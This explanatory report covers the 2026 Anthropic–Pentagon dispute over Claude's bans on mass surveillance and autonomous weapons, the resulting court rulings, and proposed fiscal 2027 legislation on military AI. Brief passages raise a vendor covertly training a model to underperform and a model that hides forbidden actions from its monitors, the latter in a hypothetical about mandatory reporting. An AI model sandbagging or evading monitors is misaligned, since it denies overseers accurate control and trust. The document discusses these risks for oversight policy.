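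Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one, and allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The ban on autonomous warfare was stricter than the Pentagon's own rule, Directive 3000.09, which lets the military field an autonomous weapon once senior officials have approved it.

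Anthropic had no technical way to enforce either ban. It could not see what troops typed into Claude or read the risk scores that the government version of the model recorded for prompts. If an officer had used Claude for a prohibited purpose, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from the Pentagon, a contractor or the press.

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language for three months. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

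Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

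The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government require companies to fill its orders before other customers'. Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use it, so no court had to decide whether the act lets the government rewrite a company's terms of sale or make it retrain a model. The government would have had a stronger starting position than Truman had in *Youngstown*, because it could have cited a statute. Anthropic could have answered that the duty to serve the Pentagon first does not require a company to sell it a different product. The threat later caused the government trouble because it implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, and three days afterward Hegseth announced that the company was a danger.

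Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. At 3:47 the next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, though the Pentagon and some others would have six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with the company, which as written included business unrelated to defense.

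The paperwork came afterwards. Michael's four-page risk assessment is dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, writing "I think we are very close here". Anthropic received notice of the determination later that day. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

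### Two statutes aimed at sabotage

An agency that wants to ban an untrustworthy contractor normally uses suspension or debarment, which give the company notice and a chance to respond. Congress has twice given officials a special power to deal with dangerous technology. In 2010, members worried that an enemy could hide malicious code or counterfeit parts in the computer equipment the Pentagon was buying from a global industry. Their concern led to 10 U.S.C. 3252, which lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive systems.

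The other statute, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Congress passed the act the year after the government ordered civilian agencies to remove antivirus software made by the Russian firm Kaspersky. The act gave agency heads in general a power similar to the one the Pentagon already had.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose sabotage counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
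| What the secretary may do | Exclude a supplier from work on national security systems | Exclude a supplier's products from the Pentagon's information technology more widely |
| Warning to the company | The statute requires none | Notice and 30 days to respond, unless an urgent national security interest justifies a shorter procedure |
| Notice to Congress | Yes | Yes |
| Where the company can sue | A federal district court, under general administrative law | The D.C. Circuit |

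Before using section 3252, the secretary must consult procurement officials and determine in writing that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available", as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explained. The secretary must also tell committees of Congress which less intrusive measures the Pentagon considered and why they would not work. A Pentagon regulation also requires a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

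Section 4713 gives a company more warning but more limited access to the courts. According to *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026), a company has 60 days after receiving notice to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, and no trial judge hears the case first.

Neither statute allowed everything that Trump and Hegseth had announced. Government lawyers conceded in court that Hegseth had no statutory basis for barring military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Lawfare pointed out that a government-wide ban would have required separate exclusion orders from the secretary of homeland security and the director of national intelligence, with 30 days' notice to Anthropic. Neither official seems to have issued one.

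The Justice Department described the section 3252 designation much more narrowly than Hegseth had. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the department's lawyers told the court that contractors could keep using Claude on work for other customers, and could even use it under a general license to write software for a Pentagon national security system. A company that had read only Hegseth's post would have concluded otherwise, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about the risks of being associated with it.

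### Who decides what Claude may do

The government's case rests on who should answer for military decisions. Hegseth wrote that the destiny of the armed forces belongs to the commander in chief and the American people, "not unelected tech executives". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but that the Pentagon faces uncertainty during an operation when a supplier it depends on keeps control over lawful uses. Thayer works at the America First Policy Institute and filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit.

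Michael said that in a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its bans. A commander under missile attack cannot wait for a software company to answer the phone. Judge Lin treated the leaders' statement as an offer to make exceptions and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations. Both descriptions are fair, because granting exceptions by phone is more flexible than a flat ban but leaves the decision with the company.

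In his memo, Michael also called Claude a "black box" that its maker might fill with hidden biases. Users cannot inspect a language model's reasoning the way engineers inspect ordinary code, and the company that trains the model determines much of its behavior. A firm that objected strongly to a military use could perhaps train the next version to perform badly at it. The government produced no evidence that Anthropic had done this or planned to, but the concern would apply even to a vendor that had signed an "any lawful use" contract.

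Anthropic argued that its bans reflected the limits of the product. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He argued that AI allows surveillance of Americans on a scale that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about them than its user intended. He also wrote that Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

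This argument works better for weapons than for surveillance. Testing can show how often a model mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, and a ban based on such errors should loosen as models improve. The objection to mass surveillance is only partly about errors, because a model that sorted Americans' data perfectly might worry Anthropic more. The company acknowledged this when it said that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values". That was a policy judgment, which a company may make, but the government had a point when it asked who had elected Anthropic to make it.

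The Pentagon could have avoided the dispute by winding down its relationship with Anthropic. *D.C. Circuit Review*, on the administrative law blog Notice & Comment, contrasts that option with the Pentagon's use of the supply chain statutes. Anthropic's lawyer made the same point at the appeals court, saying the Pentagon was free not to buy from the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government answered that this would not remove Claude from products that other contractors supply. Judge Lin noted that Michael's memo never mentioned this problem and that ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontracting with barred companies.

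### The March injunction and the April refusal

Anthropic sued on 9 March in both courts, because the two designations rested on different statutes with different routes to review. On 26 March Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction, which barred the government from carrying out Trump's directive, Hegseth's directive and the section 3252 designation while the case continued. She stated that the Pentagon did not have to use Claude and could switch to other suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency stay. The two sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

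Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a stay, which would have suspended the section 4713 exclusion during the case. A panel of three judges, Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, refused on 8 April. According to MeriTalk, the panel weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to Anthropic against putting judges in charge of how the Pentagon obtained vital AI "during an active military conflict", the war in Iran.

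The judges decided only who should bear the risk while the case continued, and they agreed to hear it quickly. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reported that Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the order "a resounding victory for military readiness", which overstated it. The judges called the legal questions "novel and difficult". According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, they did not yet know how broadly section 4713 defines a supply chain risk, or how urgent a threat must be to justify shortened procedures.

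According to the law firm Jones Walker, they also told the parties to brief whether the court had jurisdiction, whether the Pentagon had taken the specific kind of procurement action that the statute covers, and whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them to the Pentagon. Judge Lin had already found in March that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it.

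### Judge Lin's ruling on speech

In March Michael made the government's most alarming claim, that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. By the summer the government had abandoned that claim and relied instead on the risk that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that a deployed model is static. The company cannot access it, and must train a new model to replace it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it.

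On 27 August Judge Lin granted summary judgment, which decides a case without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute. She ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim.

Judge Lin began with the First Amendment. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for that response. The government argued that a dispute over contract terms was not speech. Judge Lin disagreed, because Amodei had been debating the proper limits on the government's use of AI in essays, interviews and public statements. She relied on the officials' own words for motive. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons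 its risk had grown.

The government then had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the terms without speaking publicly. Judge Lin found that it had not proved this. The two bans had been in place for about two years, during which the Pentagon gave the company high security clearances and never recorded a supply chain concern. Officials first raised one after the dispute reached the press.

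This part of the ruling is the most open to challenge. Hegseth's ultimatum was about contract terms and came two days before Amodei's public refusal. In his post, he complained about a "veto" as well as the company's rhetoric. An appeals court could conclude that the refusal alone would have led to some kind of exclusion. But it would be harder to explain why a refusal required a ban on all business between Anthropic and every military contractor.

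Judge Lin also considered the *Pickering* test, named after a 1968 Supreme Court case, which gives the government more leeway when it manages its own employees and contractors. She held that it did not apply, because punishing a company across the economy goes well beyond managing a contract. She added that the government would lose under that test too.

### Due process and the meaning of "adversary"

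The Fifth Amendment requires fair procedure before the government takes away certain interests. Damage to a company's reputation does not normally qualify on its own, but it does when the government also removes a legal right. Officials had labeled Anthropic a threat and removed its right to compete for federal work. Judge Lin relied on a D.C. Circuit decision issued nine days earlier about Hesai, a firm the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. Unless it had a specific reason for urgency, the government had to show Anthropic the unclassified evidence and let it reply before acting.

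A chance to reply would have made a practical difference, because Michael's main fear was a "backdoor" through which Anthropic could interfere with a model in use, and the company could have explained that none existed. The claim of urgency was also hard to reconcile with Hegseth's instruction that Anthropic keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

Judge Lin then considered section 3252, which defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary might sabotage a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert it. She read this as covering covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly in a contract and offered to leave. The government argued that a company so hostile in public might turn to sabotage if it failed to get its way. She found nothing to connect public hostility with sabotage, and wrote that a supplier does not become a potential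 adversary whenever it "stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms".

Hegseth had also skipped steps that Congress and the Pentagon's own rules required. He asserted that no milder measure was available but left no record of considering one. His six identical letters to congressional committees lacked the discussion of milder measures the statute requires. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while negotiating the contract. Judge Lin concluded that the stated reasons looked like a pretext. Besides the email of 4 March, she pointed to the government's continuing talks with Anthropic about its newer model, Mythos, which the National Security Agency had begun to use, according to news reports.

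### Why the separation-of-powers claim failed

Anthropic also argued that Trump had no authority, under any statute or the Constitution, to order every agency to stop using its products. This *Youngstown* argument was the only claim that Judge Lin rejected entirely. She reasoned that under *Dalton v. Specter*, a 1994 Supreme Court case, a claim that the president exceeded a statute is not by itself a constitutional claim. She also found that Anthropic had cited four procurement statutes only in passing and had not shown that Trump clearly exceeded whatever constitutional power he has over the agencies he supervises.

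The loss made little difference to Anthropic, because the judge could still order agencies not to carry out a directive that violated the First Amendment. That loss matters more for anyone hoping to use *Youngstown* to limit a president's orders on military AI. Anthropic could not point to a statute that plainly forbade Trump's order. Justice Jackson's lowest category applies when the president acts against the will of Congress, so it is of little help when Congress has not expressed its will on the subject.

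Judge Lin held that Anthropic was entitled to have the designation set aside and to a permanent injunction. She refused even a seven-day pause because the government had complied with her March order for five months without reporting any harm. The government normally has 60 days to appeal such a judgment, and it is unclear whether it appealed.

### The D.C. Circuit's answer

The section 4713 case had the opposite outcome. At the argument on 19 May, Judges Katsas and Rao asked whether a court could second-guess Hegseth at all. Katsas said the model was "still unpredictable" even if the company meant well, and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Judge Henderson sharply criticized Hegseth's decision.

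On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas, joined by Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in its systems posed a risk covered by the statute, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). They also held that Hegseth had acted within the 2018 act and the Constitution, since weighing the risks of new technology was his responsibility. Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the act's definition of a supply chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

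The two rulings conflict only in part. Section 3252 requires an adversary, while section 4713 requires only a person who might, among other things, "manipulate" a product. The San Francisco case also covered Trump's government-wide order and Hegseth's ban on private dealings, which made the response look far more like punishment. But the courts disagree about how much proof a secretary needs. Judge Lin looked for evidence that Anthropic might sabotage its model, while the D.C. Circuit majority accepted the judgment that an opaque product from a vendor the Pentagon no longer trusted was risk enough.

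If the majority is right, the power is broad. Most frontier models are opaque and unpredictable, so the only other thing a secretary would need is a loss of trust. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, warned that the ruling widens the range of conduct that can make a company a supply chain risk. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Frazier objects that the majority relied on a dictionary to define key terms when Congress's own words pointed to other kinds of threat.

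On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). By 20 November, the court had not decided whether to take the case. Morse expects that it will, because it has overturned panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Three cases are a small sample, but the conflict with Judge Lin's ruling gives the judges another reason to take this one.

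| Action | What it covered | Latest known ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's post, 27 February | Use of Anthropic's products by all federal agencies | Unlawful; Judge Lin barred agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's post, 27 February | All business between military contractors and Anthropic | Unlawful; the government conceded it had no statutory basis |
| Section 3252 designation | The Pentagon's national security systems | Unlawful; Judge Lin ordered it set aside |
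| Section 4713 exclusion | Claude in the Pentagon's information systems, including through contractors | Upheld; request for rehearing pending on 20 November |

Claude can therefore return to civilian agencies, and contractors can use it for other customers, but the Pentagon can keep it out of its own work. The Pentagon could have achieved something similar in February by declining to renew a contract, although the supply chain label does more damage to Anthropic's reputation and reaches subcontractors more directly.

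### A delegated power in new hands

Congress wrote both statutes to keep out hidden sabotage. The Pentagon used them against an American company with a Top Secret clearance, over a disagreement the company had aired partly in public. National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* suggests that Congress did not anticipate this, and points out that the 2018 act does not expressly let the D.C. Circuit suspend an exclusion while it hears a case. Drafters who expected the targets to be firms like Kaspersky would have had little reason to include that power, though it matters a great deal to an American firm that loses most of its defense business during a six-month case.

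The safeguards that Congress did include worked unevenly. Notice to Congress failed almost completely. Hegseth's letters left out the explanation the statute requires, and the committees do not appear to have asked for it. The requirements for written findings and reasons worked better, but only because Anthropic had billions of dollars at stake and went to court, where a small supplier might have accepted the Pentagon's terms.

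Even Judge Lin's ruling does not protect the two bans. She accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI vendor, and it may consider a vendor's limits when choosing. Courts can review how the government excludes a company and whether it is punishing speech, though the D.C. Circuit's ruling shows that this review may be light, but they cannot make the Pentagon accept a promise not to use AI for mass surveillance. Because other suppliers are willing to sign "any lawful use" contracts, a vendor that insists on such a promise mainly removes its own model from the work. Several members of Congress responded with bills that would put such limits into law, so that they would apply whichever supplier the Pentagon chose.

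A contractual limit on military use lasts only as long as the contract, and the Pentagon can end it by refusing to renew or by buying from another vendor. The vendor may never learn of a breach, and the public learned of this dispute only because both sides made it public. A court can protect the vendor from some kinds of retaliation, but nobody can compel the Pentagon to keep observing the limit after the contract ends.

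## The fiscal 2027 defense bill and the attempt to write the rules into law

After the Anthropic dispute, several members of Congress tried to legislate limits on military AI that would bind every supplier and every president, mainly through the defense authorization act for fiscal 2027. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill with detailed rules on autonomous weapons and AI, while the House committee's draft mostly required the Pentagon to update its own policy. Negotiators then produced a joint text dated 8 December 2026, which had apparently not received a final vote or been signed by that date.

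### The bills behind the Senate text

Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, traces most of the committee's language to a bill by Jack Reed of Rhode Island, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, and Chris Coons of Delaware, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that writes the Pentagon's spending bill. They introduced it on 8 June, three days after Trump ordered the update of Directive 3000.09. On 10 June the committee approved the defense bill with most of their text, which the Republican majority had accepted. The full committee worked in closed session, so outsiders cannot tell what the Republicans asked to change.

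The committee also used substantial portions of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona and Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, both Democrats. Kelly called his version the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, and "ultimate human responsibility" is now one of the two main standards in the committee's text. Much like the directive, Kelly's bill defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "select and engage" targets by itself once activated. Another bill in Congress defines it more broadly, as any weapon system that can "identify, select, or engage" targets by itself. Under that wording, a missile launcher that only identified targets by itself would count as autonomous, even if a soldier chose every shot.

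Three Democratic senators, Adam Schiff of California, Elissa Slotkin of Michigan and Kirsten Gillibrand of New York, introduced separate bills. Liang found the committee's text less specific about domestic surveillance than these bills. Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, for example, defines "pattern-of-life analysis" as using data over time to map a person's habits and associations, and has a separate term for dossiers, watchlists, scores and profiles organized around an individual.

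Gillibrand's bill would also fill the directive's largest gap. It puts target recommendation for lethal operations on a list of "high-consequence" uses, along with autonomous weapons and cyber operations that affect outside networks. An official at least as senior as an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to approve each application in writing before the military used it in operations. Approval would require realistic testing, a legal review, a record of known failure modes and a way to override the system. The Pentagon would have to notify the armed services committees 15 days before first deploying a new category of high-consequence AI, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances, and identify the accountable human decision-makers. Current law requires no such advance notice.

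### What the Senate committee adopted

The Senate Armed Services Committee says in its summary that the bill "codifies in statute" the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons and AI capabilities, meaning that it writes an existing executive policy into law. According to Liang, the text does this and adds a good deal more.

The bill requires the Pentagon to ensure that personnel exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is the directive's standard, and that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". It then lists what a system needs in order to meet those standards:

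- operators can supervise it;
- they have a way to intervene or to end an engagement;
- fail-safes let people take manual control;
- it gives its controllers enough data to monitor it;
- it keeps records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets;
- it operates within international law, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy.

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who checks whether weapons work under realistic conditions, would have to ensure that these systems perform as expected "against adaptive adversaries". A central repository would record failures, unintended behavior and near misses. In *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, Rocco welcomed the repository and the privacy assessments the bill also requires. The bill would bar the use of AI for a decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

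The headline of Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) overstates the bill, which bans lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Pentagon has long said that some autonomous weapons meet that standard. Liang reads the committee as largely endorsing lethal autonomous weapons, since it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Bloomberg Law also describes a ban on using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. Its effect would depend on the exceptions, and Liang considers the surveillance language loose, which is reason for some caution about how much the ban would prevent.

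The list of design requirements may change more than the two standards do. The rocket-launcher drone from the earlier example could pass the directive's senior review even though nobody supervises it. If the Senate's list applies to every autonomous weapon, the drone would need a communications link so that someone could watch it and call off an attack. If an enemy jammed the link, the Army would have to choose between bringing the drone home and letting it continue unsupervised. Commanders would object, with some reason, that they most want a drone that can act alone when its link is jammed. The Pentagon could answer that a drone "allows for" supervision if its link works in normal conditions. A court or a committee might have to decide whether that is enough.

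The duty to record a system's targeting logic raises a similar problem. Engineers can write down the logic of a missile that homes in on one radar frequency, but nobody can do that reliably for a large neural network. A program office could save the model's version, inputs and outputs, which would help investigators after a bad strike but wouldn't fully explain why the model recommended what it did.

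The test office may also lack the resources to do the checking the Senate rules would require. According to Liang, the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. If Congress accepted the cut and passed the Senate rules, a much smaller staff would have to check a new and difficult class of systems.

Most of the committee's other AI provisions promote adoption. The full text, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), has fifteen consecutive sections on AI and data, and only two have titles about weapons or the use of force. Others concern AI agents "at scale and speed", security standards for those agents and a forecast of demand for AI. One section, which began as a bill by Kelly and Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, requires a study of whether troops lose essential skills when they rely on AI. This matters for any rule about human judgment, because an officer who can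 no longer read a sensor feed unaided is poorly placed to overrule the software.

### Reporting worrying model behavior

Section 1634 of the Senate bill is closer to Gillibrand's proposal than to the Coons and Reed text. Both would require AI companies to report "materially concerning model behavior", which they define in nearly the same words. The examples in both include evading safeguards, deceptive behavior and "unauthorized autonomous action". The committee left out some of Gillibrand's examples, including capabilities related to chemical or biological weapons and the automation of research toward more powerful AI. Some of these might still fall under the committee's general phrase about behavior that affects national security, but a company would have more room to argue that it didn't have to report them.

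The committee's version also covers fewer companies. It applies to a contractor with AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total, if it has spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years or supplies a model from a company that has. Gillibrand's bill covers any company that provides the Pentagon with a frontier model, though the defense secretary decides which models count.

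Suppose a company selling a model to the Pentagon finds in its own tests that the model has learned to hide a forbidden action from its monitors. The Senate section would work roughly as follows.

1. The company decides whether the behavior could materially affect national security, the contract or military operations. If it could, the company must report it.
2. If the behavior presents an "acute national security risk", the company has 72 hours after becoming aware of it. The notice must describe the behavior, the model affected and any steps taken to contain it.
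3. The defense secretary passes the notice to the contracting officer and several technical offices.
4. Within seven days of receiving the notice, the secretary tells the two armed services committees.

Companies might disclose a less urgent discovery more slowly, because they would submit their information with each bid and then certify at least every 90 days that it remained accurate. The section's clause on acute risks covers models "developed, controlled, or used by the contractor", which would seem to include a model the company had never sold to the Pentagon.

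This is among the more promising ideas in the bill. In the Anthropic case, the appeals court accepted an opaque model and a loss of trust as enough of a risk. Regular reports on how models behave would give a secretary better grounds for acting than distrust, and give a judge evidence to check. But the company makes the first judgment about what is "material", and the section names no penalty for a wrong one, so the Pentagon would have to rely on ordinary contract remedies or fraud law.

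The bill that Gillibrand and Jim Banks introduced in the autumn contains much the same reporting duties, so the senators could still pursue them through that bill if the defense act omitted the section.

### The House draft

The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, in the subcommittee draft of May 2026, takes a lighter approach. Section 1513 would give the secretary one year after enactment to revise Directive 3000.09 and related guidance. The new policies would have to include eight elements, such as criteria for sorting systems by risk, requirements for override mechanisms, and procedures for fielding a system quickly after its software changes. Words such as "appropriate", "operationally responsive" and "combat-effective" leave the Pentagon to decide how strict to make each element.

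| Subject | Senate committee text | House subcommittee draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | Congress sets requirements and puts the existing review into law | The secretary, within a year of enactment |
| Human judgment | "Appropriate levels", plus "ultimate human responsibility" | No standard; the policy must take human involvement into account when sorting systems |
| Stopping a system | Operators can intervene or end an engagement; fail-safes allow manual control | "Realistic and combat-effective" requirements for intervention and override |
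| Records | Data and logic behind target selection | "Appropriate" requirements for auditability and traceability |
| Testing | Realistic conditions against adaptive adversaries, checked by the test office | In proportion to mission risk |
| Failures | A central incident repository | A reporting program with protection for people who report in good faith |

Section 1513 does not contain the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment," so a secretary could delete the phrase from the directive and still satisfy the House list. A secretary who wanted a looser directive could even cite section 1513 as the reason for rewriting it.

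The House draft is better than its reputation in two respects. It explicitly covers AI that recommends targets or shapes operational plans, which Directive 3000.09 leaves out. It also requires a report to Congress at least every six months until the end of 2032 on which systems and uses the Pentagon has reviewed and whether it approved, restricted or suspended them. The annual lists under current law cover only lethal autonomous weapons, so a committee would learn about targeting software for the first time through these reports.

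Section 1501, on AI incidents, is also firmer than the rest. An incident includes any event in which an AI system operates outside its approved limits, or could foreseeably have caused significant harm. For some incidents, the Pentagon would have to write a plan to fix the problem and confirm the fixes were in place before anyone used the system again. Troops, civilian staff and contractors could report problems, such as a model repeatedly labeling buses as rocket launchers, and would have some protection from retaliation for doing so.

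Writing rules into law can speed up the military's use of AI as well as restrain it. Section 1512 of the House draft would codify a goal Hegseth set in his January memo, to put new AI models on the Pentagon's central platforms within 30 days of their public release. A later secretary who thought 30 days too short for proper testing would still have to report to Congress on progress toward the goal through fiscal 2030.

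### From the committees to the December text

The bill had an unusually difficult passage, for reasons that had little to do with AI. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) reports that the House committee approved its version 44 to 12 in June and the Senate committee then approved its own 18 to 9. On 30 June the House rejected the rule that would have brought the bill to the floor. It adopted a second rule by three votes on 21 July and passed the bill the next day, 216 to 212.

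Most House Democrats voted no because of the war in Iran. Adam Smith of Washington, the senior Democrat on the House committee, said that supporting anything in defense meant "de facto supporting this war" (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). House Republicans had also arranged to attach the SAVE America Act, a disputed bill on voter identification, before sending the measure to the Senate. In the Senate, a motion to begin debate on the committee's bill failed on 14 July by 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed. Democrats blocked it over the war, which also held up the AI rules their colleagues had written.

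The December text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is named for the chairman of the House committee. Its nine divisions include acts on the State Department, water projects and forests. In the titles on procurement and research, the negotiators kept proposals from both chambers, such as the House's regional hubs for weapons testing and the Senate's plan to make a science advisory board permanent. They also included sections on "operational autonomy requirements" for unmanned surface vessels and on deputy directors for the test office, as well as a plan for Army-style reconnaissance units built around drones.

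Those two titles do not show what happened to the rules on human judgment, because both committees had placed those rules in later titles. The Senate text and the House draft are best treated as proposals until Congress enacts a bill. If the House and Senate do not pass the December text before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, the bill dies and the new Congress must start again.

### A command for drones and robots

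The Senate bill would also allow, but not require, the president to create a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command (RASCOM). Section 917 provides that the president "may establish" the command, and nearly every duty in the section applies only "if RASCOM is established". The committee's summary likewise uses the word "permitting", but Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the bill creates the command, and Liang wrote that the committee recommended mandating it.

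The verb affects how long the command would last. In 1986 Congress wanted a Special Operations Command that many Pentagon leaders resisted, and it wrote that the president "shall establish" one, which meant no later president could abolish it without a new law. A president who set up the robotics command under section 917 could presumably close it again.

The section would still give the command useful powers. Its commander would train forces, write doctrine, set common standards and run joint exercises. The commander could also buy drones and related equipment for experiments and initial fielding, up to $20 million a contract. That limit would not apply to purchases from price lists the services had already negotiated. The Army, Navy, Marine Corps and Air Force would each have to create career paths for people who operate these systems. The command would have its own line in the Pentagon's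 long-term budget, so Congress could see what it cost. It would have no responsibility for space systems, nuclear command systems or autonomous cyber tools.

The command would also judge whether robotic weapons work in operations. That fits poorly with the same bill's rules on autonomous weapons, because an organization whose purpose is to spread drones across the force would help decide whether they were good enough. The committee left the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in charge of the programs on that office's oversight list, but small, cheap drones may well not be on it. The commander would still need the senior approvals required by Directive 3000.09 before fielding an autonomous weapon.

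Hegseth announced his own Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September without waiting for the bill, and the November memo allowed for setting it up under existing powers if Congress did not legislate. A headquarters created that way could probably train people and coordinate purchases, but it would depend on the services for money, and the next secretary could dissolve it with a memo. Section 917 would make the command more secure but not permanent. In either case, the executive branch decides whether the command exists, but its degree of independence is up to Congress.

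### The interrogation precedent

Congress has codified an executive limit on the use of force against people before, and the limit lasted. After the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, Congress passed the Detainee Treatment Act of 2005, which confined Pentagon interrogators to the techniques in the Army's field manual. President George W. Bush signed it but said in a statement that he would interpret it consistently with his powers as commander in chief. The field-manual rule did not cover the CIA, and Bush vetoed a 2008 bill that would have extended it to the agency.

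On 22 January 2009, two days after taking office, President Obama issued Executive Order 13491, which limited interrogation in armed conflict to the techniques in the Army manual, for the CIA as well as the military. Congress had failed to set that limit by law, and any later president could have revoked the order on their first day in office. In June 2015 the Senate voted 78 to 21 for an amendment by John McCain, a Republican, and Dianne Feinstein, a Democrat, to put the limit into the defense act for fiscal 2016. Obama signed the act that November, with the limit in section 1045.

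Trump had campaigned on bringing back waterboarding, and in January 2017 newspapers published a draft order that would have revoked Obama's and started a review of secret CIA prisons. The White House disowned the draft and Trump never signed it. If he had, section 1045 would still have bound the CIA to the manual. The limit was still law when he left office in 2021.

This is encouraging for people who want to codify rules on military AI, but the order might have survived without the statute, because Trump said he would defer to his defense secretary, James Mattis, who opposed torture. No president has openly defied section 1045, and nobody knows whether a court would have stopped one who did. The statute's clearest effect was to make revoking the order nearly pointless. It also gave CIA officers a plain reason to refuse an instruction to use banned techniques, which mattered to those who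 had seen colleagues investigated over the earlier program.

Compliance with the interrogation rule is also easier to check than compliance with the Senate's AI rules would be. An interrogator can look in the manual to see whether a technique is listed. No comparable list explains what "appropriate levels of human judgment" means for a drone or a language model. Section 1045 also requires the government to give the Red Cross prompt access to detainees, so an outsider has some chance of learning about a breach. The Senate's incident repository would depend on the Pentagon to report its own failures.

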